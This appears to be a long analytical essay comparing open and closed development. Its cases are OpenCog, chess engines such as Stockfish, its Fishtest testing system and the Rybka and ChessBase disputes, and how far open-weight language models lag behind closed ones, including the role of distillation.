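OpenCog, which aimed to produce AGI, published its code but attracted few contributors. It launched in 2008 with code from Novamente, a private AI system built by a company that Ben Goertzel led.

A programmer who downloaded OpenCog in November 2009 later complained that it wouldn't compile and that Novamente still hadn't released parts of it. Nobody outside the team seemed to be working on it, and the programmer had assumed that only insiders could contribute. OpenCog's developers replied that the core program had always worked without the private code and that they had released all the major features during 2008 and 2009. They also said they helped anyone who had trouble compiling it, and the programmer admitted to never having asked.

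But the OpenCog developers also said they had few people. A team in Hong Kong had a grant to work on the program full-time for two years, and some students in China were helping. Everybody else contributed mainly through paid contracts on related work, which didn't always advance OpenCog. People could use the program to run a virtual pet or control a small robot, but one developer conceded that the tools for building on it were very hard to understand.

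Netscape had a similar problem a decade earlier. It published its browser's code to compete with Microsoft, but outsiders found the code so tangled that, according to an account Kuan quotes, the Mozilla project had to undo and repair much of it before making progress.

Goertzel still thought openness was right for AGI. In *Transparent AGI* (2016), he called Linux "an inexact but meaningful analogue" and granted that commercial developers had built better user interfaces. But he argued that AGI is more like an operating system kernel, which takes deep technical expertise, and that open-source developers are good at such work. He expected AGI to combine many different components, and thought a large and varied community could improve parts that no company would pay a strong team to work on. He thought the argument for openness would be weaker if AGI depended on one simple trick.

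The comparison with a kernel leaves out why people worked on Linux. They could run it on their own computers from early on, and every driver they added was immediately useful to somebody. OpenCog offered little to programmers who didn't already share its long-term goal. Its contributors also had no agreed test of whether a change had brought the program closer to AGI, so they couldn't easily show that their work was worth merging.

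OpenCog hasn't produced AGI, and its developers have since begun a new version, OpenCog Hyperon, with support from SingularityNET, another organisation that Goertzel leads. Novamente had pursued much the same ideas in private and didn't produce AGI either, so OpenCog's record doesn't show that secrecy would have worked better.

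## Open and closed chess engines

Chess gives a cleaner comparison of open and closed development than web servers or operating systems do. Every chess engine, open or closed, is a program that takes a position and chooses a move. Anyone can make two engines play each other, and testers have ranked both kinds on the same lists for decades, so nobody has to guess at progress from lines of code or resolved bug reports.

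The lists use Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for human players. The scale turns the difference between two ratings, D, into the share of the points the stronger player can expect, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In a match without draws, an engine rated 100 points above its opponent would have a 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64%, chance of winning each game. The calculation uses only the difference between the two ratings, so engines rated 3600 on different lists may differ considerably in strength.

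### How Fishtest checks a change

Stockfish is an open-source engine that volunteers develop together. Tord Romstad, Marco Costalba and Joona Kiiski started it in 2008 from Romstad's earlier open engine, Glaurung. In 2013 the programmer Gary Linscott built Fishtest, which lets anyone lend the project a computer for testing edits. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* sets out the routine:

1. A contributor forks the code and makes one small change.
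2. Volunteers' computers play the edited version against the current one in fast games, with 10 seconds for each side plus a tenth of a second per move.
3. If the edit passes, the computers repeat the test with six times as much thinking time.
4. If it passes again, the contributor asks the maintainers to merge it. They read the code and may still refuse.

Fishtest is nearly the reverse of Karpathy's swarm, because strangers' computers do the checking. It sends each computer the source code of both versions of the engine to compile and play. According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, Fishtest then runs a statistical test to detect machines whose results differ too much from the others'. It also scores games in pairs, which reduces the noise from openings that favour one side.

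The maintainers value simple code as well as strength. They discourage edits that add ten or more lines, and they use an easier test for edits that simplify the code, which only have to avoid weakening the engine. Even a chess project still needs reviewers, particularly for changes that only tidy the code, which depend more on a maintainer's judgement. The guide asks contributors not to take a refusal personally.

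### When to stop playing

Suppose the edited version is slightly ahead after 1,000 games. The testers want to stop as soon as the evidence is good enough, but if they check the score after every game and stop the first time it looks encouraging, they will often mistake luck for improvement. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, avoids this problem.

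The tester chooses two hypotheses in advance. In a simplified example without draws, the first is that the new version wins 50% of its games, and the second is that it wins 51%. After each game, the computer calculates the probability of the results so far under each hypothesis, divides the second probability by the first and takes the natural logarithm. A win adds ln(0.51/0.50), about 0.0198, and a loss subtracts about 0.0202. Play continues until this log-likelihood ratio passes an upper or a lower bound.

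If the tester accepts a 5% risk of passing an edit when the first hypothesis is true and a 5% risk of failing one when the second is true, the bounds are ±ln(0.95/0.05), or about ±2.94, so play stops when the results are 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. In the simplified test, a version with 5,000 losses would pass at about 5,250 wins.

Fishtest's fast test compares a gain of 0 normalised points with a gain of 2, and its slow test compares 0.5 with 2.5. Normalised points adjust for how often games end in a draw, and at the draw rates of early 2026, each was worth about half an ordinary Elo point. The usual formulas for this kind of test then give these approximate figures.

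| True gain of the edit, in ordinary Elo | Average games in the fast test | Chance of passing the fast test | Chance of passing both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 59,000 | 0.02% | Almost none |
| 0 | 160,000 | 5% | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 260,000 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 | 160,000 | 95% | 77% |
| 2 | 59,000 | 99.98% | 99.9% |

A test with a fixed number of games and the same two error rates would need about 330,000 games. Stopping early cuts that number roughly in half for an edit worth 0 or 1 point, and by much more for an edit that is clearly good or bad.

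NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) records a real test in which an edit passed after 89,472 fast games and 95,880 slow ones. The edited engine won 23,291 of the fast games, lost 22,895 and drew the rest, which implies a gain of about 1.5 Elo. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20250802-1350* (2025) records another test, which took 309,360 games in total to confirm a gain of just over 1 Elo.

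The share of all proposals that pass depends on what people submit, but the figures in the table limit it. Suppose 5 of every 100 edits are worth 1 Elo and the other 95 are useless. About four of the good ones will pass both tests, while a useless one will pass only about once in 1,700 attempts. The overall pass rate is then 4%, and almost everything that passes is a real improvement. However, an edit worth half an Elo point fails nine times out of ten, so Fishtest rejects many small improvements.

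Checking also takes more games as an engine gets stronger, because the remaining gains are smaller. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, on the Chessprogramming wiki, lists the bounds that different engines commonly use. Some compare a gain of 0 with a gain of 10, which takes about a twenty-fifth as many games as Stockfish's fast test. Stockfish can use narrow bounds because so many people lend it computers. Testing the February 2026 edit would have taken one processor core most of a year. The Stockfish project says that Fishtest runs on tens of thousands of cores, which could finish the test in under an hour if they did nothing else.

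### Fruit, Rybka and Houdini

Engine programmers were copying one another long before Fishtest. Fabien Letouzey published the source code of his engine Fruit in 2004. He closed the code after version 2.1, and the next version came second in the 2005 world computer chess championship. By then, other programmers already had the earlier code.

Vasik Rajlich released Rybka, a closed engine that soon outplayed all others, at the end of 2005. He said he had studied Fruit's code closely and taken many ideas from it. In 2011 the International Computer Games Association, which runs the world computer chess championship, ruled that he had gone further and plagiarised Fruit and another engine, Crafty. It took away Rybka's four world titles and banned him for life. Rajlich denied copying code. Some programmers agreed with him that the panel had mistaken shared ideas for shared code, and the world chess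 federation's ethics commission later objected to the lifetime ban.

A closed engine had gained a great deal from an open one, whichever side was right about the code. In 2009 anonymous programmers published an open engine called IPPOLIT, and Rajlich complained that they had reverse-engineered it from Rybka's compiled program. A year later Robert Houdart released Houdini, a closed engine derived from IPPOLIT, Stockfish and Crafty. Houdini won several of the main engine tournaments. If Rajlich's complaint was justified, ideas had passed from an open engine to a closed one, then to another open engine and another closed one, within about six years.

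In the terms of the earlier model of copying, both the adoption share and the leak share were high. The leak share was high because anyone who bought Rybka had the whole program on their own computer and could take it apart. Most closed AI models can't be taken apart this way, because customers only send questions to the lab's servers.

### AlphaZero and its open reconstruction

In December 2017 Google's AI lab DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Until then, strong engines had examined tens of millions of positions a second and evaluated each with rules that people had written and tuned. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and evaluated them with a large neural network.

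DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's own AI chips to generate AlphaZero's practice games. AlphaZero passed Stockfish 8 after four hours of training. After nine hours, it played a 100-game match against Stockfish, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none, which is 64% of the points, or a lead of 100 Elo. Critics objected that Stockfish had played with awkward settings and a fixed minute per move. A year later, DeepMind published the results of a longer match under more normal conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Its lead had shrunk to about 50 Elo, but over 1,000 games that was too large to be luck.

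Fishtest's contributors would have had great trouble finding this. They improved Stockfish by an Elo point or two at a time, and a half-trained neural network that played worse than the existing code would have failed the fast test. Rough new approaches had the same problem in the MATLAB contests.

DeepMind kept AlphaZero's code and weights private but described its method. Within weeks, Linscott started Leela Chess Zero, an open engine that uses the same approach. It relied on volunteers to supply the practice games, so its training took many months, compared with hours for DeepMind. In early 2019, Leela lost the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) to Stockfish by 49.5 to 50.5. That May, it beat Stockfish in the next final by 53.5 to 46.5. The open project took about a year and a half to reproduce DeepMind's engine well enough to beat the best conventional one.

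Stockfish itself was catching up using its old methods. In January 2020, its developers estimated that version 11 was about 150 Elo stronger than Stockfish 8, the version that had lost to AlphaZero, and 50 stronger than version 10. The volunteers had therefore gained about 100 points, as much as AlphaZero's lead, in the two years between version 8 in November 2016 and version 10 in November 2018. Some of that gain came before the match, because Stockfish 8 was already a year old when it played. Developers usually measure such gains in games against their own older versions, which tends to exaggerate them. Even so, the AlphaZero of 2017 probably wasn't the strongest chess player in the world for more than two years.

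### A neural network from Japanese chess

Stockfish's own move to neural networks came from another open project. In 2018 Yu Nasu, who wrote programs for the Japanese game shogi, published NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a kind of small network that runs quickly on an ordinary processor. Its first layer adds up a set of numbers for each piece, according to the square it stands on. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the numbers for the old square and adds those for the new one, instead of recalculating the whole layer. Stockfish could therefore judge positions with a network and still examine an enormous number of them.

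Hisayori Noda, another shogi programmer, built the network into a fork of Stockfish. People trained and tuned it there until it was clearly better, and Stockfish merged it in August 2020. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the first version to include it gained about 130 Elo over the previous one. This advance took an outsider who worked on a different game, and a fork where the new approach could improve before it had to compete. The MATLAB contests never provided such a place.

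Closed developers adopted the idea within months. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) rates Dragon, a version of the commercial engine Komodo that uses the same kind of network, more than 100 points above the best Komodo without one. Dragon was nine points behind Stockfish, which corresponds to an expected score of 51.3% to 48.7% in Stockfish's favour.

The two open projects also help each other. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the Leela team supplied billions of positions for training Stockfish 14. Stockfish 18 used more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. For version 19, released in September 2026, the Stockfish project describes using a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions. This is distillation in which both the teacher and the student are open. It also means that some of Stockfish's present strength derives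 from DeepMind's work.

### Fat Fritz 2

In February 2021 the German company ChessBase began selling the engine Fat Fritz 2 for 99.90 euros. Doggers, in *Open Source Community Critical Of Chessbase, Fat Fritz 2*, reported that the Stockfish and Leela teams both called it Stockfish with minimal changes. ChessBase had put in its own neural network. Lichess' *Stockfish vs ChessBase, Round 1* quotes a reply in which the company's side admitted to "overzealous boasting" on its website but maintained that the network was original and valuable, and that the packaging had always named Stockfish.

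Stockfish is licensed under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone sell a modified version as long as they pass on the source code and the same rights. Stockfish's developers said in *Our lawsuit against ChessBase* that ChessBase had concealed where its products came from, and that Houdini 6, which it also sold, was another modified Stockfish. They told ChessBase that it had lost its licence, and sued in Munich when it kept selling.

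*Chessbase, Stockfish Reach Settlement Over License Violation Claim* reports that the judge agreed in July 2022 that the developers could end a licence in this way, but asked the two sides to try to settle. They settled in November. According to ChessTech's *Chessbase won’t have Stockfish for a year* (2022), ChessBase admitted that it hadn't complied with the licence and agreed not to distribute Stockfish for a year. It also had to put notices on the web pages for both products and appoint someone to check its compliance. Lichess pointed out that Stockfish's developers got no money, not even for their legal fees.

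The licence was enforceable, but it gave the project credit and source code, not income. It also worked only because ChessBase distributed the program to its customers. A company that runs a modified copy on its own servers and sells only the output isn't distributing the program, so this version of the GPL doesn't require it to publish anything.

### The ratings, year by year

The longest record comes from SSDF, a group of Swedish volunteers who played engines against each other at tournament speed until the end of 2023. The table shows their top-ranked engine at the end of selected years.

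| Year | Leader | Kind | Rating | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14 | Closed | 2709 | Athlon 1200 |
| 2005 | Shredder 9 | Closed | 2808 | Athlon 1200 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | Closed | 2902 | Athlon 1200 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | Closed | 2935 | Athlon 1200 |
| 2008 | Rybka 3 | Closed | 3238 | Intel Q6600 |
| 2010 | Rybka 3 | Closed | 3227 | Intel Q6600 |
| 2012 | Rybka 4 | Closed | 3221 | Intel Q6600 |
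| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | Closed | 3241 | Intel Q6600 |
| 2014 | Komodo 7 | Closed | 3295 | Intel Q6600 |
| 2015 | Stockfish 6 | Open | 3334 | Intel Q6600 |
| 2016 | Komodo 9.1 | Closed | 3366 | Intel Q6600 |
| 2017 | Komodo 11 | Closed | 3406 | Ryzen 1800X |
| 2018 | Stockfish 9 | Open | 3502 | Ryzen 1800X |
| 2019 | Stockfish 10 | Open | 3529 | Ryzen 1800X |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | Open | 3573 | Ryzen 1800X |
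| 2021 | Stockfish 13 | Open | 3578 | Ryzen 1800X |
| 2023 | Leela 0.26.3 | Open | 3586 | Graphics card |

A faster computer raises every engine's rating, so yearly gains mean something only while the computer stays the same.

| Period | Top rating's average gain per year |
|---|---|
| 2001 to 2007 | 38 |
| 2008 to 2012 | −4 |
| 2012 to 2016 | 36 |
| 2017 to 2021 | 43 |

Comparing only the middle two rows overstates how much Fishtest sped up progress, because the flat years before it are partly an illusion. Houdini was beating Rybka in tournaments by 2011 but never led this list. The calculation also leaves out the jump to Rybka 3, because the list switched to a faster computer that same year and the two effects can't be separated. A fairer comparison is with 2001 to 2007, when every leader was closed and the top rating rose about as fast as it did after 2013.

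Fishtest helped Stockfish gain about 120 Elo in the first twelve months. Stockfish had finished fifth in TCEC in 2011, and it won in 2014. In the forum thread *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, the engine tester Kai Laskos called the pace impressive and thought that probably only Rybka had matched it, between its first and third versions. Rybka was a closed engine with one main programmer, though he had Fruit to learn from.

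An open engine that had been behind improved much faster than its closed rivals for a while and caught up, and open engines have held first place since 2018. But the top rating has not clearly risen any faster, so these figures don't establish that open development is faster in general. The rating may have become harder to raise because the best engines now draw most of their games, so maintaining the old pace could be an achievement.

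Stockfish has continued to improve. Pohl (2026) plays its successive versions against one another with half an hour per side, from openings that favour White so that fewer games end in a draw. On his scale, Stockfish rose from 3811 points with version 16 (June 2023) to 3905 with version 19 (September 2026), a gain of about 30 a year. Each older version's rating is uncertain by about nine points. The Stockfish project reports larger gains for new releases, including up to 44 points for version 19 over version 18, where Pohl measures 30. The difference may be because the gains shrink in slower games.

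### Who leads now

The open-source engine Stockfish leads in ordinary chess and has won every main event of TCEC and of Chess.com's engine championship since 2021, but the closed engine Torch is close behind. In June 2023, the Stockfish team declared top engine chess to be "firmly in the hands" of open-source teams. Chess.com released Torch the same year. *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* gives Torch's first version a rating of 3531 and Stockfish 16 a rating of 3544. Torch's developers include Andrew Grant, who had earlier written the open engine Ethereal.

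The volunteer testing group CCRL also rates engines on variants of chess. At the end of 2025 Torch was ahead of Stockfish on CCRL's list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. By February a new version of Stockfish had retaken first place, according to CCRL (2026). Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives these ratings, from just before Stockfish 19 joined the lists:

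| Engine | Kind | Fischer random | Chess324 (324 starting positions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless 0.9.0 | Open | 4101 | 3822 |
| Stockfish 18 | Open | 4093 | 3829 |
| Torch v4 | Closed | 4081 | 3805 |
| PlentyChess 8.0.0 | Open | 4076 | 3809 |

Torch trails Stockfish by 24 points on the second list, so it could expect to score about 46.5% against Stockfish. If engines on that list improve about as fast as they do in Pohl's tests, that gap is less than a year's progress. Stockfish also has a strong open rival in Reckless, which leads the Fischer random list, though by too small a margin to be sure it is really ahead.

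### How far the comparison carries

Chess suits Fishtest unusually well. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so results can be measured exactly without asking users for their opinions. Each game takes seconds or minutes, so it needs little computing. Volunteers can also test edits on the actual engine, whereas contributors to language models usually have to use a much smaller version. Over 13 years, Fishtest has played more than 10 billion games using about 20,900 years of processor time, equivalent to only about 1,500 processor cores running day and night.

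The closed rivals were also small. One man wrote Houdini, and a handful of people at most worked on Komodo. A company that sold 10,000 copies of an engine at ChessBase's price would take in about a million euros, enough to employ a few programmers for a few years. A free engine of the same strength takes away many of those customers, and Houdini hasn't had a new version since 2017. The chess comparison is therefore between a large open community and closed teams that had fewer people and probably less computing power, whereas in language models the closed labs have more of both.

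DeepMind is the only rich closed lab to have taken up chess since Stockfish began in 2008, and its engine, AlphaZero, beat Stockfish. Defenders of closed labs can fairly call AlphaZero the most relevant case in the history of chess engines, because DeepMind tried something that volunteers couldn't afford and that their testing system would have rejected. Supporters of open source answer that Stockfish's biggest single jump came from a shogi programmer's network, which needed no such resources, and that volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero in a year and a half. But they could rebuild it because DeepMind had published how it worked. DeepMind also soon moved on to other problems, so Leela and Stockfish were trying to catch up with an engine that had stopped improving.

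## Open and closed language models since 2023

Closed models have led nearly every broad test of language models since 2023, so the debate is about how far behind open-weight models are and whether they are catching up. Estimates of the lag from 2026 range from about two to ten months, mostly because researchers use different tests and define catching up differently.

### Looking back from an open model

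One way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model. Raschka did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which rates models from different years on one scale.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind on that day |
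|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag between open and closed models grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Measuring the lag only on release days therefore makes the best open models look closer to closed models than they usually are.

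Epoch AI measures the lag on each day of a period and takes the average, using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found an average lag of three months and an average gap of about 7 ECI points for January 2023 to October 2025. For January to May 2026, the averages were four months and 8 points.

The two figures for the gap, four months and 8 points, seem inconsistent. Leading models were gaining 14 to 15 points a year on this index, so 8 points should take six to seven months. Epoch AI itself compares the gap to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

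The explanation is Epoch AI's generous definition of catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of them. An open model that is probably a little worse can therefore count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

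For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. By scores alone, Kimi was at least five months behind. But a two-point gap is small given the uncertainty in both scores, so the two models would probably count as tied under the 5% rule, and Kimi's lag would be measured from a later closed model.

### Public and private tests

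A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Developers can download the questions in a public benchmark and train their models on similar ones, which is harder to do when the questions are private.

For most of these benchmarks, the researchers set a threshold at every 5% of the maximum score. They measured the time from when a closed model first crossed each threshold to when an open model did, which gave them about 110 measurements. They left out cases where an important model that hadn't been tested might have crossed the threshold first.

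Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. If so, the private results are closer to what a user would notice. But private tests may be unfair to open models. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can lower a model's score. Some of the private questions had also reached closed labs, which could have raised those labs' scores.

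The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. According to Digital Today, CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five areas and found it roughly level with GPT-5, released in August 2025.

Kimi K3's ranking depends heavily on the test. It came third on SWE-bench Verified but tenth on the Vals Index, which tests more practical work, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

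### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that open developers catch up twice as fast in each new era of language models. They divide the years since 2022 into three eras and use different benchmarks for each, because models eventually get nearly full marks on the old ones. They measure how long open developers took to match the closed model that began each era.

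| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 |
| Reasoning | o1 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |

(The first figure runs from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.5 Turbo, to July 2024.)

The third era has two rows because Cloutier and colleagues weren't sure which closed model to use. Most experts date the era from Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the team's tests. With only three eras, the choice has a large effect on the trend.

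These are forward-looking lags, which start with a closed model and measure how long open developers take to match it. Raschka and Epoch AI measure backward-looking lags, which start with an open model. Forward-looking lags can't include the newest closed models, because no open model has matched them yet. An average lag for closed models released in the past six months would include only those already matched, so it would be under six months however slow open developers were.

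A shorter wait for open models to match closed ones may also mean only that all developers are moving faster. The leading closed labs released a new model every 213 days on average in the first era and every 51 days in the third. By the time Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released two better versions.

The comparison across 17 benchmarks reached the opposite conclusion, finding that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. This can be true even if open developers caught up faster in each successive era. A closed lab jumps ahead at the start of an era and others gradually catch up, so a trend that begins just after R1 will look worse for open models than one that begins in 2023. The comparison also ended before the release of Kimi K3, which brought open models closer again on several public tests.

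Even for R1, the two methods give different dates for when it caught up. Raschka counts it as matching the closed models of 130 days earlier, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of o1. Cloutier and colleagues scored it 12.1 points below o1 and conclude that R1 caught up only with a new version four months later.

Together, these measurements show no clear trend since mid-2024. Astral Codex Ten puts the gap at six months and describes it as stable for several years, which is a reasonable summary if one gives the private tests some weight.

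Closed labs' lead may also be larger than any of these figures, because they can use a model internally before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished GPT-4's training 218 days before releasing it. Open developers also take time to release their models, so only the difference between the two delays adds to the lag.

### Hacking tests

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open and closed models on the skills needed to attack computer systems. It reports two kinds of test from 2026, one of which was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a security hole in a program, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also open, did about as well as one released five months before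 it.

In the second, models had to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the strongest closed model of its time. Open models therefore seem further behind on long tasks, although AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

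AISI concludes that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It adds that the shorter lag doesn't show whether open developers will soon match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Other estimates are similar. A Lyptus Research study using 291 tasks found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the newer GLM-5.3 on a special version of Epoch AI's index and found a lag of six to seven months.

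In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* points out that Moonshot released Kimi K3 only ten weeks later and that it rivalled leading American models on important benchmarks. But K3's general ability doesn't refute an estimate about hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a much larger gap in writing code that exploits security holes, though that result is uncertain because CAISI based its estimate for K3 on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

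### From lag to rate

Two measurements of the lag are enough to estimate how fast open models improve compared with closed ones. Suppose the lag falls from 12 months to 4 over two years. Open models start where closed ones were 12 months before the period began, and finish where closed ones were 20 months into it. They have covered 32 months of closed progress in 24 months, so they have improved 1.33 times as fast. If the lag changes from L₀ to L₁ over a time T, then

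open rate / closed rate = (T + L₀ − L₁) / T

The same calculation gives much smaller advantages, or none, for the real measurements:

| Measurement | Lag at start | Lag at end | Time between | Open rate / closed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking tests | 8 months | 5.5 months | About 12 months | 1.2 |
| Raschka, R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro | 130 days | 64 days | 653 days | 1.10 |
| Raschka, Llama 3.1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro | 71 days | 64 days | 834 days | 1.01 |
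| Epoch AI, 2023–25 to 2026 | 3 months | 4 months | About 21 months | 0.95 |

(AISI's lags are the midpoints of its ranges. The time between Epoch AI's averages runs from the middle of one period to the middle of the other.)

In Raschka's figures, open models seem to have improved 10% faster than closed ones if the comparison starts with R1, but only 1% faster if it starts with Llama 3.1 six months earlier.

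The formula also assumes that closed models improve at a steady rate. Suppose instead that they gained 8 points a year before the two years in the example and 15 points a year during them. As the lag fell from 12 months to 4, open models would make the 8 points of gains from the last slow year and the 25 points from the first 20 months of faster progress. They would gain 33 points while closed models gained 30, so they would improve only 1.1 times as fast, even though the lag fell by the same amount as before.

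Even a reliable figure of 1.33 wouldn't show that collaboration is faster, because catching up is easier than leading. A follower knows which goals are achievable and often roughly how the leader reached them. It can avoid some of the leader's failed experiments and train on the leader's outputs. These advantages run out as the follower catches up. In the example, the lag falls by four months a year, so it would reach zero after one more year. Open developers would then have to find the next improvements themselves, and the earlier trend doesn't show how fast they could do that.

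Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extrapolated the shrinking lag between open and closed models as a partly joking exercise. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. But he also found that the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a different Artificial Analysis index.

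Stockfish is better evidence for open development than open-weight language models are, because it overtook its closed rivals and has mostly stayed ahead. Open-weight models haven't overtaken theirs, and most come from individual companies with very few outside contributors. If they did start to improve faster, the reason might be good engineers or a larger budget at Moonshot or DeepSeek rather than open collaboration.

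### How DeepSeek followed o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, which is a model trained to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI kept the weights and training details private, and users saw only a summary of the steps. But OpenAI did say that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from its successes. It also said the model's answers improved when it had more time to think.

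Cloutier and colleagues mention two earlier hints: an OpenAI paper on rewarding a model for correct reasoning steps, and the company's hiring of Noam Brown, who had built game-playing programs that plan ahead. By mid-2024, every major lab was publishing research on letting models reason for longer before answering.

DeepSeek already had a suitable method of its own, GRPO, which it had published in February 2024. The model answers the same problem several times, and a program checks each answer. GRPO then compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

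advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning, so DeepSeek didn't need to see o1's hidden steps.

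R1 came out in January 2025 with its weights and a description of its training. Epoch AI reports that several other labs also built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less computing. It compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran once one had shown it was possible. Ideas also spread when researchers talk or change jobs, and when outsiders work out a method from limited public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

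### What distillation adds

A developer can distil a closed model without having its weights, because the model's answers are enough. DeepSeek's own experiments show how well this can work. The company trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on answers from R1, with these results:

| Model | Active weights | AIME (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (advanced science) |
|---|---|---|---|
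| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

(Active weights are those the model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion weights in total.)

Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the computing needed several-fold on the science questions and by a factor of hundreds or more on a set of maths problems. These savings vary too much between tests to show much about general ability, so Epoch AI also looked at broader evidence. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation.

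Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation gives a developer the equivalent of several times its actual computing power, but probably not ten times. If the figure were four, a developer with a tenth of a leading lab's computing power could do as well as one with four tenths that didn't use distillation. It would still be behind the leading lab, and would probably need its own reinforcement learning to build a strong reasoning model. Distilled models can also do well on benchmarks but worse on tasks that need broad knowledge.

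By April 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI says MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. About 4 billion are enough to distil R1, so 100 billion could have made a real difference to MiniMax's models. In late July, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its own accusations against Chinese companies. @IT reports that the White House also hinted at sanctions and at banning American companies from using Chinese models.

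Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek said it hadn't deliberately trained R1's base model on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it used contained text from OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't settle the matter because none of these companies publishes its full training data. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses of distillation.

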